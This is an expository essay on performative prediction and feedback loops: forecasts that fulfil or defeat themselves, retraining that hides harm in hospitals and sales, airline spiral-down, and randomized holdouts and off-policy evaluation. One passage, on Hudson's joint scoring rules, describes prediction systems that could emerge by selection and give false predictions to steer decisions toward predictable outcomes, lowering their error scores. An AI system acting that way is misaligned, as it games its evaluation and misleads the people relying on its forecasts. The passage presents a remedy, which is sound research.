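Convergence shows only that the forecasts match the outcomes they helped produce. Suppose a project's chance of success depends entirely on the support it gets, and managers give support in proportion to the forecast, so that a forecast of 50% produces a 50% chance. A model that forecasts 50% for every project is stable and right on average, but half the projects fail. If the model forecast 100% for every project, it would also be right, and all of them would succeed. Perdomo proved that some forecasts can always be found that influence outcomes and still match them on average, but that such forecasts can have the highest performative risk of any available and explain none of the differences between cases.

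*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. Because the therapy has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who don't.

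In an invented example, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without the therapy. Among an equal number with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.65 when patients with fast-growing tumours receive the therapy and 0.75 when they don't, because the two groups' survival rates are then further apart. If the hospital stopped treating these patients, it would see the model's AUC rise while 20 more of every 100 of them died within six months.

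Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this can happen in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. They proved that if the treatment harms neither group and the hospital now reserves it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC never falls, however accurate the model was on the old data. In simulations, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

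A rising AUC can also accompany a benefit. In their setting, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
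| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital could also check whether its model is calibrated, which means, for instance, that 40% of the patients with a 40% forecast survive. The model forecast 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive, so this check would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model which is calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it has been useless for decisions, because either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. But poor calibration doesn't show whether the change was good or bad, and retraining would hide the change. The new model would forecast 20% for these patients and would be calibrated and stable.

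Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar loop that involves retraining. Their hypothetical hospital doesn't offer a scarce life-support treatment to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant, so the patient isn't treated and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0%. If the treatment improved in the meantime, the hospital would not find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prophecy can obstruct learning even when it doesn't change the outcome, as with patients who would have died even if treated.

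Minimizing performative risk does not prevent harm either. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 70% or lower brings no extra care and is at least 20 points too low. Any higher forecast brings extra care and is more than 50 points too high. The most accurate forecast is therefore 70%, which leaves these patients with a 90% chance of death.

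### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A warning that a customer is about to leave is useful only if somebody can prevent the departure. Suppose a model gives each of 100 customers a 60% chance of leaving. The company calls all of them and persuades half of those who would have left to stay, so 30 leave. The model then appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two, although it was right about what would have happened without the calls.

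Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same effect in an alert for septic shock. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, and the alert looks like a false alarm. They note that the models accompanied by the most successful treatments may appear the least accurate, so a hospital might abandon a model that is saving lives. In *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026) give a similar example from business, in which a shop restocks early because a model predicts a shortage. Sales stay level, and an analyst who later looks at the records may conclude that demand was stable all along.

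A model's accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to its influence. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish changes that a model causes from outside changes such as an ageing population. To help tell them apart, Xie and colleagues recommend storing each forecast with the model version, the rule for acting on the forecast, the action taken and any staff override. They acknowledge that this record doesn't show what would have happened under a different action.

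Retraining a self-defeating model can produce an endless cycle. Suppose the company calls customers only if their forecast risk of leaving is at least 50%. The first model forecasts 60%, so the company calls, and 30% leave. The retrained model forecasts 30%, so the company doesn't call, and 60% leave. The next model therefore forecasts 60% again. No forecast is stable, because any forecast of 50% or more results in 30% of customers leaving, and any lower forecast results in 60% leaving.

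The convergence theorem doesn't apply here, since a tiny change in the forecast can make the outcomes jump. Rules with a cutoff are common. In Wisconsin, for example, students' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff below which schools step in to help. Even without cutoffs, a stable model can be hard to find when forecasts strongly influence outcomes. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which researchers doubt that any efficient method exists.

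An organization can get round this if it is willing to use several models and choose between them at random. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They studied "no regret" learning methods, which over time do as well on average as the best fixed model would have done on the same cases. If an organization mixes all the models that such a method has produced, it can get as close to stability as it wants, given enough rounds. The proof needs no assumption about how forecasts influence outcomes.

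Each round requires deploying a new model, which a large platform might manage only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo present a method that needs far fewer rounds. Making the mixture ten times closer to stability adds a fixed number of rounds, whereas with earlier methods it multiplied the number. That fixed number grows with the number of parameters, so the method seems best suited to small models. Farina and Perdomo also call the old assumption of weak influence "patently false in practice", but show that where it holds, averaging the parameters of their mixture gives a single stable model.

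A stable mixture can still lead a company to lose customers it could have kept. Suppose the company with the 50% cutoff forecasts 49% for a random two-thirds of its customers and 50% for the rest. It calls only the second group, so 60% of the first group and 30% of the second leave, which is 50% overall. No single forecast would fit these data much better, so the mixture is very nearly stable. But if the company called all its customers, only 30% would leave.

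### Performativity without confounding, and the reverse

Confounding is a fault in the data a model learns from, while performativity concerns the data that appear once people use the model, and either can occur without the other.

The radiotherapy example has no confounding. The hospital used to treat everyone, so nothing could have influenced both the choice of treatment and survival. The model correctly predicted survival under the old policy. The harm came from using its predictions to set a new policy, because they did not estimate how patients would fare without treatment.

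Gordon and colleagues' estimates for Facebook campaigns were confounded, but they could not affect anyone's purchases because the campaigns were already over.

Confounding and performative effects also need different remedies. Recording a buyer's commitment may remove confounding from a sales log, but it doesn't stop sellers from neglecting customers with low forecasts. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework compares models only with one another and never with having no model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. A manager would probably ask about that effect first. It is a gain of 20 units a month for the product whose sales settled at 40, and additional deaths at the hospital.

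### When the output is a recommended action

A forecast influences outcomes through what people do in response. A system that recommends actions can account for this by making a separate prediction for each action. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest this for the bank, which could predict the risk of default at each interest rate. If the model forecasts a 10% risk at a low rate and 15% at a high one, charging the high rate doesn't make either forecast wrong.

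This works only if the predictions describe what each action causes. In the example of the executive and the committed buyer, the win rate with the executive falls from 47% in the log to 35% once managers follow the recommendation on every deal. A company that checked the forecast would find it 12 points too high. But if it instead compared 35% with the 28% of deals it used to win without the executive, it might well decide that the advice was working, although its overall win rate had fallen from 37.5% to 35%.

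The result of an action can also depend on uptake, the share of cases in which people follow the recommendation. Suppose a short route takes 20 minutes when empty and steadily longer as more drivers use it, up to 40 minutes when they all do, while a longer route always takes 30. If a navigation system recommends the short route to everyone, the advice saves time only while fewer than half the drivers follow it. An executive's time is also limited, so a visit may achieve less when every deal gets one.

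Recommendations also need a different measure of success. Perdomo notes that the loss doesn't have to measure prediction error. If the loss is −Y, the negative of the outcome, the performatively optimal model is the one that produces the best average outcome. Stability can't distinguish between models under this loss, because changing the model doesn't alter outcomes already recorded, so every model counts as stable.

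Judging a recommender by the accuracy of its predictions can reward bad advice. In Hudson's intensive care unit, death is 90% likely without extra care and survival is 80% likely with it, so outcomes are easier to predict when the care is withheld. Correct predictions would lead the unit to give the care, and their average squared error would be 0.16. A system that falsely predicted more than 90% mortality with extra care would lead the unit to withhold it. The false prediction would never be tested, because no patient would receive the care, and the system's average squared error would be only 0.09.

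Hudson argues that selection alone could produce systems that do this, without anyone designing them to, for example if competition favours systems with better accuracy scores. The proposed remedy is to have two or more systems predict the results of every action and to score each on how much it beats the others. Steering the unit towards a predictable action then helps all the systems equally, so none of them gains by it. Hudson proved that if every system knows the true probabilities, its best strategy under this scoring is to predict the results of the chosen action honestly. Hudson also found that the method improved both predictions and decisions in a small simulated environment.

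## What happens when the system learns from data it has shaped

When managers follow a recommendation, the results go into the log, and the system learns from them when a developer next retrains it. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish feedback loops in which a decision changes the outcome, such as a high interest rate that causes a default, from loops in which decisions change which cases the system later learns from. Because of the second kind, the system can keep giving bad advice even if customers respond to each action as they always did.

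### One round of retraining

In the example of the executive and the committed buyer, the system advised managers to bring the executive into every deal, because deals with the executive had a win rate of 47% and the others 28%. Suppose managers mostly comply. The next 1,000 deals are again half committed and half not, and the executive still lowers the chance of winning each one by 5 percentage points. The executive joins 480 of the committed deals and 420 of the others:

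| | Wins with the executive | Wins without the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Committed buyer | 264 of 480 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Uncommitted buyer | 63 of 420 (15%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All deals | 327 of 900 (36.3%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

The company wins 355 deals, down from 375. But in the new log, which still has only the bottom row, the win rate is 8 points higher with the executive, so the retrained system gives the same advice.

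The system still recommends the visit because of the 100 deals that didn't get one. Managers skipped the visit mostly on deals they thought were hopeless, to avoid wasting the executive's time, so only 20 of the 100 had a committed buyer. The proportion was the same among the 500 deals without the executive in the first log, so the win rate without the executive is still 28%. The executive's 900 deals would have had a win rate of 41.3% without the visit. The apparent gain of 8.3 points is therefore a baseline difference of 13.3 points plus an effect of −5 points.

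The company could look at its overall win rate instead, which has fallen from 37.5% to 35.5%. But with 1,000 deals in each period, chance alone could easily move that rate by 4 points, and a manager could also blame the market. The win rate in deals with the executive fell much more, from 47% to 36.3%, but retraining hides that drop, as it would at the hospital that rationed radiotherapy.

If managers comply more fully in later rounds and keep making exceptions for the same mix of deals, the apparent gain shrinks but never disappears:

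| Deals with the executive | Win rate with | Win rate without | Apparent gain | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47% | 28% | 19 points | 375 |
| 900 | 36.3% | 28% | 8.3 points | 355 |
| 990 | 35.1% | 28% | 7.1 points | 350.5 |

The company would win 400 deals if the executive stayed away from all of them.

### Which of these problems more data can cure

Several things go wrong in this loop, and they need different remedies.

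One effect is that overlap shrinks, because fewer comparable deals go ahead without the executive. If the company had recorded commitment accurately and adjusted for it, its estimate of the executive's effect would have been right on average in both rounds. But the margin of error would have grown from about 7 points either way to about 12, because only 20 committed deals went ahead without the executive in the second round. To regain its earlier precision, the company would need about three times as many deals of the same kind. It would need about 30 times as many once the executive joined 990 deals in every 1,000, and no number would be enough if the executive joined every deal.

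More data doesn't correct the bias from selective uptake, where managers pick the exceptions by their private judgement of the buyer. Pooling both logs, for instance, gives an apparent gain of about 12 points, with a narrower margin of error than either log alone. If managers had instead skipped the same number of deals at random, half of the 100 would have had committed buyers, and the win rates would have been 35% with the executive and 40% without. The log would then have shown the true effect, though imprecisely, and more data would have made the estimate more precise.

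If managers instead thought the safest deals didn't need the executive, and so exempted 80 committed buyers and 20 others, the win rate would be 34% with the executive and 52% without. The system would correctly reverse its advice but greatly overestimate the harm. With 100 exceptions, the apparent gain disappears if at least 39 have committed buyers.

In other settings the log has no outcome for some cases. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go when a model learns only from the cases it accepted. Its proof uses an extreme example, which can be retold in terms of lending. There are two types of applicant, and everybody would repay. The model can only treat the types as opposites, so raising its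 prediction of repayment for one lowers it for the other. It starts by slightly favouring the first type, which makes up 10% of applicants, and the bank lends only to them. They all repay, and retraining on these loans raises the model's prediction for the first type as high as it can go, which pushes its prediction for the other 90% as low as it can go.

Nobody's behaviour changed in this example, and more loans to the same type would not correct the model. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants in each. A method that reused data from earlier models did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants. Their own method did better by considering the worst case for rejected applicants. It limits how bad that case can be by assuming that people with similar credit scores have similar chances of repaying. But the bank has to know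 how similar those chances are, and it can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated this from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

Finally, decisions that followed the system's advice become precedents for later advice. The executive attended 63% of the wins in the first log and 92% after one round of compliance. A tool that searches for similar deals that ended well, as some context graphs might, would now find the executive in nearly all of them. In the log, these also look like 900 separate decisions by managers, although many simply followed one recommendation. Adding more data of this kind makes the problem worse. Storing each recommendation, as Xie and colleagues advise, would at least show which decisions followed the system's advice.

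The usual way to check a model, testing it on cases held back from training, doesn't reveal any of this if those cases come from the same log. A model that forecasts 36% with the executive and 28% without would pass. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes the same difficulty with systems that recommend products or films. Users respond only to the items they are shown, which distorts both the training data and the test data.

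### Self-confirming equilibrium

The company is approaching what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone does what seems best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe as a result contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions".

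Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, apply the idea to a single decision maker. An action a\* and a belief μ\* form a self-confirming equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- **Subjective best reply.** Action a\* has the highest expected payoff according to μ\*.
- **Confirmed beliefs.** μ\* gives weight only to explanations that predict the same long-run data as the truth does when the decision maker takes a\*.

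In their example, a woman bets repeatedly on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow. She learns only whether she won. If she always bets on green, she wins 39% of the time, more than the 33% she might expect from an even mix. She can reasonably conclude that green is the most common colour and go on betting on it forever. Black would win half the time, but her results are consistent with either green or black being the most common colour.

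The executive's deals come close to meeting both conditions. As deals without the executive become rare, the system correctly predicts a 35% win rate with the executive. It predicts 28% without, although the true rate across all the deals would be 40%. Almost no deals test this prediction, and the few that do seem to confirm it because they are weak deals, whose win rate the system applies to all deals. As with a performatively stable model, retraining changes nothing, but here the error is in the predicted result of the action that people have stopped taking.

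Fudenberg and Levine contrast this trap with the mistake described by the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that a pattern estimated under one policy may not hold under another. In their illustration, a ruler takes a quarter of the peasants' corn in peacetime and all of it in wartime. Wars are unpredictable and happen half the time, so planting is still worthwhile. An adviser notices that revenue is four times as high when the tax is high and recommends the high tax every year. The peasants then stop planting, and revenue falls to zero. That loss reveals the adviser's mistake, but no such evidence appears when a false belief keeps everyone from trying a good policy.

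The company did adopt the bad advice about the executive, but the harm can still persist because a fall of 2 points in the win rate is much harder to spot than the loss of an entire harvest.

Occasional exceptions can also mislead for reasons other than selection. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Now and then one country refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other. In the records, a country gets no benefit when it refuses and an average of 3.3 units of welfare when it grants a monopoly. If both refused at once, each would get 4 because the investor would have nowhere better to go, but this never happens, so the records don't include that outcome. A company that tries something new with one customer or one branch at a time could draw a similar false conclusion.

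### The spiral-down effect in airline pricing

Airlines provide the best-known business case of a system that gets worse as it learns. An airline sells cheap and full-fare tickets for the same flight and must decide how many seats to hold back for full-fare customers. A standard method, Littlewood's rule, compares the sure revenue from selling a seat cheaply with the expected revenue from holding it back. If a cheap ticket costs 70% of the full fare, the airline should hold back each seat that has at least a 70% chance of selling at the full fare.

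An airline forecasts full-fare demand from past full-fare sales. But some travellers pay the full fare only when the cheap tickets have gone. If the airline releases more cheap seats, these travellers buy them, full-fare sales fall, and the next forecast is lower. The airline then holds back fewer seats for full-fare customers, and the cycle repeats. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives mathematical conditions under which this happens.

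An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), includes a simulated example in which about 150 people want seats on a 100-seat plane. About 50 will buy only cheap tickets, another 50 will buy either kind but prefer cheap ones, and the last 50 will buy only full-fare tickets. The airline earns most by holding back 95 seats for full-fare customers. The manager's model leaves out the flexible group and assumes 75 cheap and 75 full-fare customers, so it recommends holding back 70, which is a moderate mistake. When the manager instead started by holding back 100 seats and updated the number after each flight based on full-fare sales, the number fell over 2,000 flights to the worst possible level.

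The manager would therefore have done better never to update the model. The forecasting method was sound and the data were plentiful, but the model was built as if full-fare sales depended only on customers, when they also depended on the airline's own decisions. Kleywegt and colleagues report that some practitioners already knew of the effect and that other researchers had reproduced it in simulations in 2001. Neither paper measures how much money real airlines lost.

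### Recommendation systems that make people more alike

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied the feedback loop in systems that recommend items such as films or songs. They call it "algorithmic confounding" when a system learns people's tastes from choices that its own recommendations influenced.

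The researchers simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user chose one item based on a fairly good idea of what they would like and on how high the system had ranked it. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that had access to every user's true tastes. In one version, they trained each system once, after 50 steps, and observed the results for another 50. In the other, they trained each system after ten steps and retrained it at each of the next 90.

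To measure how alike users' choices became, the researchers paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. For each pair, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen, then compared the result with what ideal recommendations would have produced. After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly too alike, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, all four ordinary systems made choices more alike than users' tastes justified. The effect grew with each cycle, and users did not get more enjoyment. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices the system had made most similar to someone else's.

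The simulation leaves out much of real life, including changes in taste, but it isolates the effect of retraining. In an organization, the equivalent would be sellers all coming to handle deals the same way. That would matter even if the shared method were reasonable, because the log would contain fewer and fewer examples of other methods.

Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing new systems on data from an existing one favours those that resemble it. A company that compares two recommenders on its own log may pick the one that agrees more with the old system's recommendations. In a preliminary test, weighting recorded choices to account for the system's influence made users better off and less alike. The researchers recommend that companies at least record which recommendation system was running when users made each choice.

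### How much a decision maker can lose

*Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2025) shows that when people keep learning from misleading correlations, the feedback loop can limit their losses, because acting on a false correlation often weakens it.

In Spiegler's main example, parents wonder whether chess improves their children's results in mathematics. It doesn't, but the children who like chess are exactly the ones who are good at mathematics. Suppose a share γ = 0.2 of children like chess, and making a child play against his or her wishes causes a loss of θ = 0.5, where good results are worth 1. At first only the children who like chess play, so every player is good at mathematics and nobody else is. Parents who conclude that chess causes good results make all their children play, at an average loss of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per child.

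But as children who are bad at mathematics start playing too, the apparent benefit of chess falls. The process settles when a quarter of the children who dislike chess are playing. By then 40% of all children play, and half of those players are good at mathematics. The apparent benefit of chess is 0.5, which equals its cost, so parents have no reason to push more children into it. The average loss is now only 0.1. In general, the loss is γ(1 − θ) when the cost θ is above γ. Whatever the cost, the loss can't exceed γ(1 − γ), which is never more than a quarter.

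The same thing happens to the executive's apparent gain, which falls from 19 points to 8.3 and then to 7.1 as managers comply. Suppose the company considers a visit worth the executive's time only if it adds at least 10 points. With the same mix of exceptions, the apparent gain falls to 10 points when the executive joins 800 deals, so the advice should spread no further. The company still wins only 360 deals, so the feedback limits the mistake but doesn't correct it. If the company requires only 5 points, nothing stops the advice from spreading to nearly every deal, because the apparent gain never falls below 7. Similarly, every child in Spiegler's example ends up playing if the cost of playing is less than 0.2.

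This protection can fail when different groups of people adjust for different things. Spiegler calls the groups "vertically ordered" if they can be ranked so that each adjusts for everything the next one does and more. If the groups are vertically ordered and everyone has the same preferences, the long-run loss is zero. Otherwise, it can be nearly as large as it would be without the protection.

Suppose that firms are considering a useless project that costs 0.6. A firm makes a profit of 1 if both its finances and its technology are good, and nothing otherwise. Each is good in half of firms, independently of the other. Half the firms rely on a financial analyst and half on a technical analyst, and each firm takes on the project when the factor its analyst studies is good.

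The financial analyst looks at the records of firms with good finances. Those with good technology all took on the project, while those with bad technology took it on only if they had a financial analyst. As a result, two-thirds of the firms that took on the project made a profit, and none of the firms that declined it did. The project therefore seems to add 0.67, more than its cost of 0.6. The technical analyst reaches the same conclusion from the records of firms with good technology. Each analyst's advice creates the correlation that misleads the other. Half the firms waste 0.6 on the project, and their experience keeps confirming the advice.

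If the technical analyst adjusted for nothing and used only the raw correlation, neither analyst would go wrong in the long run. The financial analyst would adjust for finances and find no effect, so no firm's decision would depend on its finances or its technology, and the raw correlation would disappear too. So a company that gives one department's system extra data can make every department's decisions worse. This seems a real risk where sales, finance and operations each have a recommender that uses its own variables but learns from the same deals.

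These limits describe where learning ends up, not how long it takes or what losses occur along the way. Spiegler also assumes in the basic model that the action has no effect on the outcome, although the results also hold for actions that raise or lower it by a fixed amount.

### When a loop corrects itself

A feedback loop can correct itself if the system accounts for its own influence on the data. In the airline example, if a flight sells all 50 of the seats it held back, at least 50 people were willing to pay the full fare. Treating this as a demand of exactly 50 is one cause of the spiral. Eren and Maglaras (2010), in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*, propose a forecast that treats sales from a sellout as a minimum for demand. If the airline holds back too few seats, they sell out more often than they should, the forecast rises, and the airline holds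 back more. They proved that in the standard model, where each customer wants only one kind of ticket, the number of seats held back converges to the best number.

They also describe a simpler rule, published by van Ryzin and McGill in 2000, that needs no forecast. The airline holds back more seats if the held-back seats sold out on the last flight and fewer if they didn't. If cheap tickets cost 70% of the full fare, the airline could raise the number by 3 units after a sellout and lower it by 7 otherwise, so that it stays level on average when the seats sell out 70% of the time. This should work even for the flight with flexible customers. At any number well below 95, the seats held back would nearly always sell out, and the rule would raise the number.

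Both methods need information that the log may not contain. The proof by Eren and Maglaras assumes that when the airline sells exactly the number of seats it held back, it knows whether it turned anyone away. Without that information, the method settles on a number one seat too low unless the airline sometimes tries a higher one. An error of one seat hardly matters, but a sales log that doesn't include managers' reasons for making exceptions is missing much more important information.

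A loop can also correct itself if people choose actions for reasons unrelated to the outcome and the system doesn't drop the less common action too soon. In the earlier example, action C wins 45% of deals, and action B wins 30% but is four times as common. If each seller copies a randomly chosen win, C's share of deals rises from 20% to 27%, then 36%, 46% and 56%, because the ratio of C to B grows by half each round. If every seller copies the most common action among the wins, C disappears after one round. Under the first rule, sellers win fewer deals than if they always chose C, but they keep trying both actions for long enough to find the better one.

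Hardt uses a similar condition to prove that retraining can converge even when forecasts strongly influence outcomes. The model may change how often each kind of case appears, but no kind may vanish. With unlimited data, the model can predict rare kinds of cases as well as common ones, but it can't predict a kind that is missing from the data. The proof covers only features included in the model's data, so it doesn't rule out bias from a hidden confounder such as commitment.

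If the log has no record of an alternative, someone has to try it. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that people escape a bad self-confirming equilibrium only if they experiment enough with actions they currently think are worse. Patient decision makers have more reason to experiment because they have longer to benefit from what they learn. But even a patient person may not escape. The woman betting on the urn might try black, lose several times by bad luck and go back to green permanently. Battigalli and colleagues add that large policy experiments can be very expensive and that the results of small ones may not hold more widely.

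They also prove that if two policies can both persist in this way, and one reveals more about the true situation, the more revealing policy does at least as well. This is because someone following it can see what the other policy would achieve, and would switch if the other were better. A company that sends the executive to nearly every deal sees only what happens with the executive. If it left the executive out of a random share of deals, it would see the 40% without the executive as well as the 35% with, and with enough deals it would stop following the advice.

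## How an organization can find out whether an action works

The most reliable way to learn what the executive contributes is to choose the executive's deals at random, for example by coin toss. The toss doesn't depend on a buyer's commitment, so about half the buyers in each group will be committed, and other unrecorded differences will tend to even out too. Methods that interfere less with managers' choices require more assumptions.

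### Randomizing the action

A trial must be large enough to distinguish a 5-point loss from chance. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the executive makes no difference. The number of deals it needs in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ and p₀ are the win rates with and without the executive. For the true rates of 35% and 40%, this comes to roughly 1,500 deals per group. An effect half as large would need about four times as many.

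A company that finishes 1,000 deals a year would need three years. In one year it could reliably detect only effects of about 9 percentage points or more, and a company with 200 deals a year could detect only effects of about 19 or more. Few sales tactics are likely to make that much difference.

A small company can still learn from a test, because choosing between two options takes less evidence than proving that they differ. If it adopted whichever option had done better after 1,000 deals, it would choose wrongly about 5% of the time, compared with 23% after 200. If managers noted each buyer's commitment before the coin toss, the company could compare buyers with similar commitment and would need about 1,200 deals per group instead of 1,500. Branches can also pool their results. An action that staff take every day, such as sending a reminder, is much easier to test than one reserved for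 large deals.

### Randomizing the advice

Managers may not accept a coin toss in place of their own judgement. The company can instead randomize whether they see the recommendation and leave the decision to them. Suppose the executive joins 50% of deals when managers see no advice and 80% when they do. The advice then changes what happens on 30% of deals. The executive lowers the chance of winning each of those by 5 points, so the overall win rate falls by 1.5 points, from 37.5% to 36%. Dividing the change in wins by the change in uptake recovers the executive's effect:

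−1.5 points / 0.30 = −5 points

To detect the smaller difference, the company would need about 16,000 deals in each group, eleven times as many as before, which would take 32 years at 1,000 deals a year. If it instead adopted whichever policy had done better after the first year, it would choose the worse one about 31% of the time. Most small organizations can therefore use randomized advice to check only for large effects.

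The division is an example of what economists call the instrumental-variables method. It requires that chance decides who sees the advice, that advice on one deal doesn't affect another, and that the advice affects the result only by changing whether the executive joins. The last requirement can easily fail. Suppose seeing a recommendation prompts managers to prepare better, which adds 2 points to the win rate. The difference between the groups would then be +0.5 points, and dividing by 0.30 would make the executive appear to add 1.7 points to the win rate. The division more than triples the error from any such side effect.

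The method also assumes that no manager does the opposite of what the software recommends out of contrariness. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) makes a similar assumption, following work by Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist in 1994. Even if these assumptions hold, the result applies only to deals where the advice changed the manager's decision. That doesn't matter here, because the executive has the same effect on every deal. It could matter elsewhere, because managers might follow advice mainly when they are unsure, and an action may work differently in those cases.

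Comparing the deals where managers followed the advice with those where they ignored it would bring back the confounding, because managers chose which advice to follow.

People's response to advice also changes as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed this. Managers may come to trust the software too much, start ignoring it, or learn when it is right. They may also apply what they learn from it to deals where they see no advice, which distorts a trial that randomizes each deal separately.

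Suppose managers who see the advice on half their deals start inviting the executive to 65% of the others. The gap in uptake shrinks from 30 points to 15, and the gap in wins from 1.5 points to 0.75. Dividing the gap in wins by the gap in uptake still gives −5 points, but the trial understates the harm of introducing the system by half.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing the decision-makers instead. Some see the advice throughout, some never see it, and others start or stop at staggered dates. Comparing new users with people who have never had the advice shows its immediate effect, and comparing long-standing users with new ones shows the effect of habit. The decisions of people who have just lost the advice show whether using it has improved or weakened their own judgement. The estimates are less precise than those from simpler designs, and a company with six sales managers would struggle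 to fill all the groups.

The company needs to record what the software would have recommended on every deal in the trial, including those where managers saw no recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment. The company can then look separately at the deals on which the software would have recommended the executive.

### Holdouts and exploration

A single trial measures an action's effect only during the period in which it ran. To keep measuring, a company can maintain a permanent holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases that people handle without the system's recommendations. Comparing average results inside and outside the holdout shows whether the system as a whole is helping. The company can't learn this from its overall win rate if the market is also changing.

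In the example, after managers followed the recommendation for one round, the executive joined 90% of deals and the win rate fell from 37.5% to 35.5%. An experiment with a 10% holdout, in which managers kept to their old habits, would need about 51,000 deals in total to detect that 2-point loss reliably. Comparing deals with and without the executive inside the holdout would not show the executive's effect, because managers there would still send the executive mostly to committed buyers and the old 19-point gap would reappear.

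To measure the effect of the action itself, the company has to randomize the action on some cases, which computer scientists call exploration. Randomizing also preserves overlap. If the system's advice raises the win rate by 5 percentage points, a company that chooses the other action on 10% of deals loses 5 wins in every 1,000 deals. If the system is wrong, as it is about the executive, the company wins more deals while it explores.

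When an organization has many cases, choosing actions at random in a fairly small share of them can be enough. *SimBank* tested this with a simulated bank that processes loan applications. It trained models on 100,000 cases and varied the share that received random actions instead of following the bank's usual rules. The models' performance stayed roughly constant until more than 95% of the cases followed the rules, so about 5,000 random cases were enough. The number of random cases matters as well as the share, and 5% of a log of 1,000 cases is only 50.

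### Testing a new rule on old data

If chance chose the actions and the company recorded the probabilities, it can use the log to estimate how well a rule would work before anyone adopts it. This is called off-policy evaluation. The simplest version gives more weight to cases in which the logged action was unlikely under the old rule but likely under the new one:

Estimated average outcome = (1/n) × Σ [π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] × Yᵢ

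Here p is the company's probability of choosing the logged action, π is the new rule's probability of choosing it, and the sum is over all n cases.

Suppose software sent the executive to a random 80% of 1,000 deals. The company won 280 of the 800 deals with the executive and 80 of the 200 without. To evaluate a rule that never sends the executive, the company gives each deal with the executive a weight of 0 and each deal without a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimated win rate is 5 × 80/1,000 = 40%, which is right.

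Now suppose the executive missed only one deal in 1,000. That deal gets a weight of 1,000, so the estimate is 100% if the company won it and 0% if it didn't. If the executive joined every deal, the log contains no evidence about the new rule. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

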